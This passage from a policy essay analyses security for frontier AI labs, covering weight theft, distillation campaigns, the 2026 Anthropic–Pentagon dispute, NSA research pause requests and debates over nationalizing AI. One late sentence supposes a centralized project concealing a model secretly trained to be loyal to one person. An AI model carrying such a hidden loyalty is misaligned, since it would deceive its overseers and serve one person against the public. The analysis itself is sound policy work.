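Some companies' safety policies make protection depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind recommends protection around SL4 for models that could automate AI research, despite "substantial innovation costs". But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its condition that this level of protection "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". OpenAI's policy, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective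 than that competitor. Each condition makes sense for the company that wrote it, but if every lab waits for the others, none will adopt the stronger protection.

### Subsidies, contracts or a rule for everyone

A government could pay part of the cost. Brundage suggests public and philanthropic funding for research on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it. He also suggests tax credits for chip companies that bring the technology to market sooner, and he wants funding for openly published software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Many labs could use the results instead of each paying for the same work. Arnold would go further and treat security spending as a "strategic co-investment" by the government, which would strengthen the leading labs financially.

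Subsidies work best for buildings, hardware and shared research. They are less useful as compensation for delay, since a government can't give a lab back its lost months, and the lab may value that time more than any grant. Taxpayers would also be helping companies that can already raise tens of billions of dollars, and some of the money would pay for things the companies were going to buy anyway.

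Procurement terms are a cheaper option for the state. A government can refuse to buy AI from a lab that lacks certain protections, as Congress has told the Pentagon to do. Brundage suggests that governments also promise to consider confidential computing in future contracts, so that chip companies can expect a market for it. The government would probably pay through higher prices, and a lab with little interest in the contract would feel little pressure to comply. A lab could also secure only the copy of its model that it sells to the government, which would do little good if the commercial copy were nearly identical.

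A rule that binds every American lab deals with the incentive problem most directly. If all of them slow down by 10 per cent, none loses its place to another. If the government enforces the rule, foreign states will also not find an American lab that ignored it. Researchers who dislike the restrictions could not escape them by joining another American lab. The labs' investors and customers would bear most of the cost, which seems fair, since they also receive most of the benefit.

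None of this requires an intelligence partnership. The government would need a standard, inspectors and penalties, but no agency would have to brief the labs on foreign plots or vet their staff. Intelligence officials might help write the standard, but they could do so without working with any particular lab. Nevo and Ladish both argue that companies underinvest in security, and that argument therefore supports regulation much more than it supports the middle form of the claim.

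A national rule's main weakness is that it doesn't bind foreign labs. The rival in the example was foreign, so an American rule would leave the lab still at break-even. If the true slowdown were 20 per cent, the country would lose part of its lead under the rule, and the rule's supporters would have to argue that the reduced danger to the public was worth it. An agreement with other countries would remove the disadvantage but be much harder to reach and to check.

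### Does guarding the weights help if abilities leak anyway?

The case for paying these costs also depends on a rival needing the weights. Sceptics argue that a rival can get much of what it wants by learning how the lab trains its models or by copying the models' outputs.

The know-how is harder to protect than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Six of these were added to the existing list of ways to steal weights, including drawing an employee into conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from people who have left the company. Their experts thought even amateurs could manage several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or tricking employees.

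Even very valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism, which is central to most current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

Basic precautions are cheap, and many labs may already take them. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against states to change how a lab works. At the level meant to stop standard state operations, employees would have to report certain relationships, submit their social media posts for review and work from home only at approved locations. They could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, a serious handicap now that AI writes so much of the labs' code. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

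The study's experts mostly agreed that such measures were necessary for strong protection and very costly. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that cost. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of the secrets would cost too much and would rather concentrate on the weights. He points out that governments can more easily restrict access to the hardware required to use a stolen idea than stop people from talking.

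Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory about it. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

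Securing the weights would not stop an attacker from distilling the model from its answers. The isolated network in RAND's 2024 plan could send out 50 gigabytes a month, enough for about 11 billion tokens of plain text. If a lab used that allowance to answer customers' questions, an attacker posing as a customer could collect billions of tokens.

Other defences may help. CISA recommends that labs subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful for training a rival model, and that they share information with cloud platforms and other model providers, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals. A lab can do both without secret intelligence. But a lab that changes its answers will sometimes suspect an honest customer, who then gets worse answers without knowing why. The government can also help to identify the culprits,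 which is useful help of the kind the weak form describes. In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration planned to share intelligence on these campaigns with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

These leaks reduce the value of guarding the weights. Suppose that in the earlier example, distillation and careless talk would erase half of the lab's six-month lead whether or not the weights were stolen. Strict security would then save only 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 months, and the lab would break even at a slowdown of 5 per cent instead of 10.

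Stealing a model still gives an attacker more than distilling it, and sooner. A stolen copy works as well as the original from the first day. To distill a model, an attacker must already have a fairly good model of its own, then collect the original's answers and train on them. Even ten billion tokens of answers would fill only about 45 gigabytes, while RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, so the attacker has to get most of its training data elsewhere.

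A distilled model is also likely to be worse than the original. Kratsios wrote in his April memo that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He had a political reason to play down Chinese models, but Brundage had made a similar point about DeepSeek's R1. Brundage did not think anyone had proved that R1 learned partly from OpenAI's o1, but even if it had, he noted, it still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. Kimi K3's scores suggest that the gap can be small, at least for models that are already on sale.

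The gap should be largest for models that a lab keeps internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so a rival would need the weights or an insider who could collect its outputs. These models could also do the most to speed up a rival's research.

A lab may only have to pay for SL5 on each model for a short time. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that a determined state can always build last year's model. If that is right, the states that only SL5 can keep out could soon build a comparable model themselves. The lab could then move its model to cheaper protection that still keeps out criminals and terrorists, and reserve SL5, which is slow and expensive, for its newest weights.

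## Would a lab that accepts government protection keep its independence?

A lab that accepts government help gives officials new ways to pressure it. No frontier lab is publicly known to have a full security partnership, so the best evidence on how a government might use that pressure comes from other industries and from events in 2026.

### How could a lab become dependent?

The government can revoke the security clearances it grants. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned within days. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees held clearances and it expected little effect on its business. A lab whose insider-risk team relied on classified warnings would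 have lost much more. It might also have struggled in court, because the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that judges should be reluctant to review clearance decisions. However, trial judges did strike down orders in 2025 that suspended clearances at several law firms.

Secrecy creates another kind of dependence. People who receive classified information promise in writing not to disclose it, even after they leave the job. A lab's head of security might be unable to tell directors without clearance why a product must be delayed, or to tell the public that an agency's demands have become unreasonable. British law similarly forbids companies to reveal some surveillance orders. In February 2025, after newspapers reported a secret order for access to encrypted iCloud data, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers but could not confirm that the order existed.

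A lab's buildings affect its independence less, unless the government owns them. If officials withdraw approval of a lab's cleared room, the lab loses the classified files but keeps the room. A lab that used one of the government-owned data centres Nevo proposes could lose access to the computers that run its models.

Officials who help protect a lab also learn what its models can do and where its defences are weak. The same officials may be buying those models or deciding whether the lab should release them. A lab would find it hard to bargain over a contract with officials who know its vulnerabilities.

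How much pressure this creates depends on how much of its own defence the lab still provides. Suppose a lab alone has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and government help cuts that to 10 per cent. If the lab maintains its own defences, losing the help only returns the risk to 20 per cent. But suppose the lab has disbanded its insider-risk team and would face a 40 per cent risk without help. Accepting help then makes it less safe overall if the chance of losing that help is more than one in three.

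Some government help also outlasts the partnership. Flaws that the lab fixes after government testing stay fixed, but the government's warnings stop as soon as the partnership ends.

### What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

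On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also describes a government-wide ban from Trump and an order from Hegseth that went beyond the government's own purchases, barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

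The Pentagon's case rested largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. He pointed out that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He doubted that the software would keep working if Anthropic objected to a mission. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

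Michael's worry is reasonable for a customer, since an army does not want a supplier to change its tools during a war. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not obviously justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. She found that the designation before her was retaliation for public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

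On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which relied on a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that law without any bad motive, because the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

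| Government measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation under the narrower law | Lin struck it down in August |
| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 law | The appeals court upheld it in September, and it remains in force |
| Order barring contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Government-wide ban | Lin blocked it |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), published on 20 November, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since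 2018. Both disputes could go on for years.

The courts did protect Anthropic, but slowly. The Pentagon's 180-day period ended on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled, and the department has since said it no longer uses the company's products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Part of the risk the majority identified was that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training each new version. Labs guard their weights mainly to keep that kind of control. A lab could reassure the Pentagon by handing over a copy of the weights that the military could alter itself, but the lab would then find it much harder to enforce limits on how the model is used, and a thief would have another copy to steal.

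### Could Anthropic count on the same government for protection?

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so one of the agencies best placed to warn Anthropic about foreign spies answers to the official who designated the company a risk. The designation did not end their cooperation. In June, three months after it was made, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. An agency that uses a lab's models has a good reason to keep the lab safe, and even officials who dislike Anthropic gain nothing if China steals its weights.

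A week after that report, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied by taking both models offline.

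The order also affected the government's own users. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In late June, Moon (2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*) reported that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organizations. After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

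This suggests that good relations with one agency are a poor guarantee of independence, because the White House can overrule that agency. But the government used export controls, not its power over clearances or secure facilities, so a lab that had refused all security help would have been just as exposed. Turning down protection therefore preserves less independence than it may seem to.

The supply-chain designation could still make some kinds of help harder to get. A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, and a company that the Pentagon excludes has fewer potential sponsors. There is no public evidence that any agency withheld a warning from Anthropic during the dispute, though Anthropic might never have found out if one had.

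A lab in this position could probably expect a warning about an imminent theft, since passing one on takes the agency little effort and serves the government's own interests. It would have less reason to count on help that takes years of staff time and goodwill, such as vetting employees or testing defences every quarter.

### Did the NSA ask labs to stop some of their research?

In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had privately asked labs to pause work that might help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every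 lab agreed to the pause.

On 8 December the NSA told Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in the same statement that described its collaboration with the labs. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, treats this as pushback against the reported request for a pause. But as DiMolfetta noted, the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its answer is compatible with VandeHei's account, since officials might ask for a pause on one dangerous subject and still think they were not slowing AI in general.

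A lab may legally refuse a government request, but refusing is awkward if the people asking can make trouble for the lab in other matters. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". When a lab agrees to such a request, outsiders can't tell whether it was persuaded or was afraid of the consequences of refusing.

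VandeHei nevertheless thinks the officials acted sensibly. All three companies welcomed the NSA's later guidance on switching to stronger encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, so the government had not silenced them completely.

One reason for the request was that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. If the labs had been able to keep out a top state attacker, they could have answered that concern. Better security could therefore give a lab more freedom, even if the government provided some of that security. But it would not remove every objection. The NSA protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it would take an interest in a company that could break encryption, however well the company guarded its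 results.

Other labs might also reasonably tell the government less after this episode, in which the companies reported their progress and the government asked them to stop. Officials would then learn of the next dangerous discovery later, perhaps after a foreign intelligence service had stolen it.

### Does the home government belong in the threat model?

Most discussions of labs' security include only foreign states in the threat model, the list of attackers a defender is preparing for. One exception is RAND's warning about countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A domestic service may be able to get a court order, question employees or demand help from the lab's internet provider, while a foreign service has to smuggle in its people and equipment.

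Google's experience shows that an agency can both defend a company and spy on its data. Google apparently sought the NSA's help in 2010. In 2013, the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency and its British counterpart were copying data as it passed between Google's data centres abroad. Google responded by encrypting those links. A lab that moves weights between sites could be vulnerable to the same kind of interception.

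Advice on equipment carries a similar risk. In 2006, the US standards agency approved a random-number generator designed by the NSA. The next year, researchers showed that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. The standards agency withdrew its support in 2014, after the Snowden leaks. RAND's SL5 depends partly on a reliable source that can recommend hardware and software, and a lab has to consider whether that source would want secret access to its systems.

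A lab cannot realistically plan to defeat its own government in every circumstance. The United States could mount an OC5 operation against an American lab and has legal powers over it that no foreign state has. The lab can more realistically choose forms of help that require little access. For example, it can have government testers try to steal a harmless file, keep its own encryption keys, and ask independent experts to check any equipment an agency recommends. These precautions also limit the damage if a foreign state hacks the agency, so they make sense even for a lab that trusts its government.

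Labs in some countries have less choice about working with their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Even if a Chinese lab encrypted its weights and vetted its staff as carefully as an American one, it would have no lawful way to refuse its own intelligence services.

### Why might protection leave a lab freer?

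Many technology companies work with intelligence agencies on cyber defence without becoming obedient to them. Microsoft, for example, sued the Justice Department in 2016 over orders that stopped it from telling customers about searches of their data. In 2017, after the WannaCry attack used a stolen NSA tool, it publicly criticized the agency for stockpiling software flaws. In January 2020, it fixed a serious flaw in Windows that the NSA had reported to it. Microsoft remained a major government supplier throughout.

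Microsoft has many products and would be hard for the government to replace. A lab may depend on a single family of models, and the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic defied a Pentagon ultimatum, sued, and was still working with the NSA months later, so even a company much smaller than Microsoft has some room to refuse government demands.

A lab without government protection is not fully independent either, because a foreign intelligence service might blackmail its researchers, steal its models or secretly interfere with their training. Anthropic could take its own government to court and win part of what it asked for, but it could not expect a judge to make a foreign state return stolen weights or stop using them.

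Aya Ibrahim, a critic of the industry and senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that AI firms handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. She suggests in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that some of them may not want that oversight. OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits her suspicion fairly well, since the company asked for classified intelligence but insisted that cooperation with the government be voluntary. Anthropic fits it less well, because it has proposed legal duties for large developers, including itself.

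Ibrahim's point also shows that labs should not be independent of everything. Requiring every lab to admit security inspectors reduces their freedom, but it does so openly and applies whether or not officials like the lab. Anthropic complained that officials had singled it out for refusing their terms. A lab could accept a contractor's oversight and still object to that kind of treatment.

### Which safeguards would help?

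Other fields already use several safeguards that a security partnership could copy.

| Safeguard | Existing example | What it could do for a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits on the use of shared information | A 2015 US law on cyber-threat information, which restricted agencies from using what companies shared to regulate their lawful activities | Stop officials from using a security report in a contract dispute | Misuse is hard to prove |
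| A protective agency separate from buyers and regulators | NASA collects pilots' safety reports and removes names before the aviation regulator sees them | Let a lab admit weaknesses without telling its customer or regulator | The agency would still need secrets from the intelligence services |
| Outside audit | The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism surveillance | Find out whether officials exceeded the agreed limits | The government may be able to remove the auditors |
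| Reports to the legislature | Congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings | Reveal secret pressure to people outside the executive | It usually comes too late to prevent harm |

Written limits take little effort and are worth having, but they would not have prevented the dispute of 2026. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct as a supplier, and it needed no secrets from a security partnership to do so. Such limits can also expire, as the 2015 law did for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

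Separating protection of the labs from power over them would achieve more. The labs took their news about cryptography to the NSA, part of the Department of Defense, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In the same year, the Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic and the Department of Commerce handled the export restrictions on its models. A protective agency outside both departments could receive intelligence from the NSA and pass warnings to labs without having any say over contracts or releases.

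Britain comes closer to this arrangement. Its National Cyber Security Centre and National Protective Security Authority advise companies but do not buy weapons or license AI models. Both belong to intelligence services, though, so protection is separate from buying and regulation but not from spying. Under full separation, a regulator might not hear about a dangerous model that the protective agency had seen. The law would need an exception for serious dangers, and a broad exception could undo most of the benefit.

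Outside auditors could look into whether an agency gave fewer warnings to a company in political disfavour, which a lab cannot check itself. They would need clearances, access to the agency's files, and protection from dismissal. In January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to take most official actions.

Reports to Congress would be a suitable check on the kind of pressure VandeHei describes. A law could require officials to report every model they delay and every line of research they ask a lab to stop, with their reasons. The details could remain secret, but publishing the totals would at least answer the question the NSA left open on 8 December.

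A law could also require an agency to give notice before ending its help, except in an emergency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, and a lab might need at least as long to rebuild its own vetting and monitoring. The lab would be unable to get some of the intelligence the agency had provided from private sources.

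## Does security partnership lead to nationalization?

All of those safeguards are designed for a lab that stays private. Some people who want the government to protect AI models think the lab won't stay private, or shouldn't. They argue that the state should run the most capable models if only a state can protect them from theft and they matter enough to protect by whatever means necessary.

The argument that security partnership leads to nationalization combines two claims. The first is that anyone who accepts the case for partnership must also accept the case for a state project. The second is a prediction that labs that accept help will end up under state control, whatever they or the officials intended. The prediction could come true even if the first claim is wrong.

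### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner makes the argument most fully in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In 2024 he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected officials to react late and clumsily, as they did to Covid. He thought a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs, would then persuade them to act. The labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

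Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the government. Those researchers would not necessarily become government employees, but this is still the strong form of the claim because the state would direct the project no matter who held the shares.

On security, he wrote that a private company probably could not protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protecting them would take "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community" and infrastructure that only a government can provide. This is the middle form, but he also wrote that "in some sense" security alone was enough to make a government project necessary, which is the strong form. He gave no reason why a private lab with the same cooperation and infrastructure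 would fail.

His other reasons have little to do with theft. He thought that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, that competing startups would neglect safety, and that only a government could handle the international crisis that would follow. These may be good reasons for state control, but they would apply even if the labs' security were perfect.

Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a forecast, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a forecast helps bring about the dangerous contest it describes. That is plausible, because Aschenbrenner's essay was widely read, but it is hard to test. He expected the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

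### How the question changed in 2026

Officials had raised the idea of nationalization before. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. The department would also have to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), including "potential nationalization".

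In 2026, the debate over public ownership of AI firms was mostly about money and jobs. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, with votes and board seats. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before that. He suggested 5 per cent of each leading company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to the PYMNTS headline *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

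The plan to give a government half the votes could give it control, but the plan to give it a 5 per cent stake would not. Neither plan was mainly meant to protect against spies, so a lab could not avoid them by refusing security help.

Nationalization drew opposition from several sources. Lichtenberg quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or security. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy.

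The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closer to Aschenbrenner's argument, though from the political left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not hold. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he clarified that he wanted the state to expropriate the companies, not rescue them. He also complained that they were embedding themselves in the "Security State". For critics like him, a close partnership between labs and intelligence agencies is a reason to nationalize.

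The Trump administration took a much looser approach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the voluntary accord of September 2026 left open that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

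Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with the companies. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. But the force has no legal authority or budget (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it could hardly run a lab. Meanwhile, the military has become a closer customer of AI companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions agreements in May with eight of them to use their systems on classified networks.

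### Does needing help mean giving up control?

Airlines in the United States can't fly without air traffic control, a government service, but the government doesn't need to own the airlines. To get from the middle form to the strong form, a supporter has to show that the state can't give a private lab what it needs, or that the help works only if the state also runs the lab day to day.

Cleared defence contractors already get most of these inputs and remain private. A state manager could make researchers accept slow, strict procedures, but a binding rule could too. The strong form of the claim is most plausible for secrets that officials would trust only to their own employees, but there can't be many of these, because contractors' staff handle some of the most closely guarded American secrets.

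The phrase "at any price" also weakens the argument. A country that meant it literally could fund protection for private labs, or delay its most dangerous models until it could keep them secure. Aschenbrenner wants a project that builds AGI fast enough to beat China. The project's director would have to choose between speed and security just as a chief executive does, and the CIA's hacking-tools network shows that officials can choose speed.

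The prediction is harder to dismiss, because a government may be able to take control without a partnership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government took all the computing power needed to train frontier models, private labs would still belong to their shareholders but could not train those models.

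Outright seizure would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. A president would therefore probably need authorization from Congress to take ownership of a lab, whether or not the lab had accepted help from the NSA.

### What decided who owned nuclear and defence work?

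The US government never had to nationalize nuclear weapons, because it had paid for them from the start. By 1945 it owned the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories, although companies and universities ran many of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency a monopoly on fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress argued about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, but no company had a nuclear business to lose. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was working on the bill, and members tightened its secrecy rules. Aschenbrenner expects a spy scandal to have a similar effect on AI, but the Canadian scandal did not decide who owned the nuclear plants.

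The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run nuclear reactors under a government licence. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so American secrecy achieved less, and companies hoped to sell nuclear electricity. The government kept the weapons, for which it was the only customer, and owned the reactors' fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

AI labs today resemble the nuclear reactor business more than the bomb program. Private investors paid for the models, the public buys access to them, and foreign rivals are not far behind. But a lab that had a model far ahead of every rival's, and used it only internally, would be more like the bomb program.

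At Los Alamos, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the scientists. The Army originally planned to put the scientists in uniform, but leading physicists objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory instead. The project adopted this arrangement because it needed to recruit people who did not want to work for the Army. A state AI project might face the same recruiting problem.

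The arrangement did not guarantee secrecy, as the case of Fuchs shows. In 2000, Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives containing nuclear secrets, which turned up behind a photocopier. After more failures, the Energy Department opened the contract to other bidders instead of running the lab itself. In 2021, however, Britain's defence ministry took direct control of its nuclear weapons establishment from a consortium led by Lockheed Martin. Such an arrangement can therefore turn into state operation, though Britain's stated reason was better management rather than concern about spying.

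Private defence firms keep classified work in their own buildings. The government can accept this because it is usually the main buyer of their weapons and decides which foreign buyers may have them, so it can dictate terms without owning the companies. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Boeing, which developed bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also notes that companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Officials have less power to dictate terms to a lab with many other customers. If the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

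*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that nationalization is costly and unnecessary for keeping secrets, and that governments are merely customers for most technologies with military uses, such as electricity, steel, explosives and computing. The comparison helps show that military importance alone does not lead to state ownership. But attackers can steal an AI model, unlike a steel industry, by copying a file. Explosives are also a partial exception, since the US Army still owns plants where private contractors make them.

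The closest example of a security partnership turning into ownership is the US government's acquisition of about a tenth of the chip company Intel in August 2025. The government paid partly with money it had already awarded Intel to make secure chips for the military. It got no board seat, so it did not gain control. But if a lab takes large subsidies for secure data centres, officials will probably ask for shares. Providing intelligence warnings and attack exercises would not give them the same basis for asking.

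### Would a single state-led project be safer?

The strong form of nationalization usually implies merging the labs. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They are unsure whether centralizing would be good, but they say readers shouldn't be very confident that it would.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal because the project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and probably the government's best protection. But like a shared data centre, it would give rivals more reason to attack, and they might start before its defences were ready. It might not even give attackers fewer ways in, because spies can also get in through people and buildings, and one huge project could have more of both than several labs combined.

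Suppose an OC5 operation has a 40 per cent chance of success against a private lab and 20 per cent against a central project. If the central project is important enough for the rival to mount two independent operations instead of one, the chance of theft is 36 per cent, still slightly lower than for the private lab. With three operations the chance is about 49 per cent, so centralizing has made theft more likely.

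Hadshar and Davidson infer that centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to try harder. That is a serious problem for the strong form, since its supporters worry most about China. Hadshar and Davidson also see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't provide or require strong security at several labs, though they admit they are not security experts.

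Their main objection is the concentration of power. Competing labs have the expertise and motive to expose one another's mistakes, and they have to offer good models at reasonable prices to keep customers. A single project would have no such competitors and could more easily hide a flaw, such as a model trained to be loyal to one person. Its managers would also be close to the government, which would leave fewer independent people able to resist a coup. Rules could require outside oversight or public access, but officials could drop them later, whereas a private lab loses its income if it stops serving the public.

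Secrecy would also make outside scrutiny harder. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have both found weaknesses that Anthropic missed, and a state project could shut such testers out by classifying its models.

The state could own more than one AI project, however. In 1952, the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Several state-owned AI labs could check one another's work, though they would still answer to the same president. Supporters of a state project can also reply that private labs already concentrate power. Aschenbrenner would rather trust elections, courts and an army trained to refuse illegal orders than company boards. That is a reasonable argument about whom to trust, but it has little bearing on who is better at keeping out spies.

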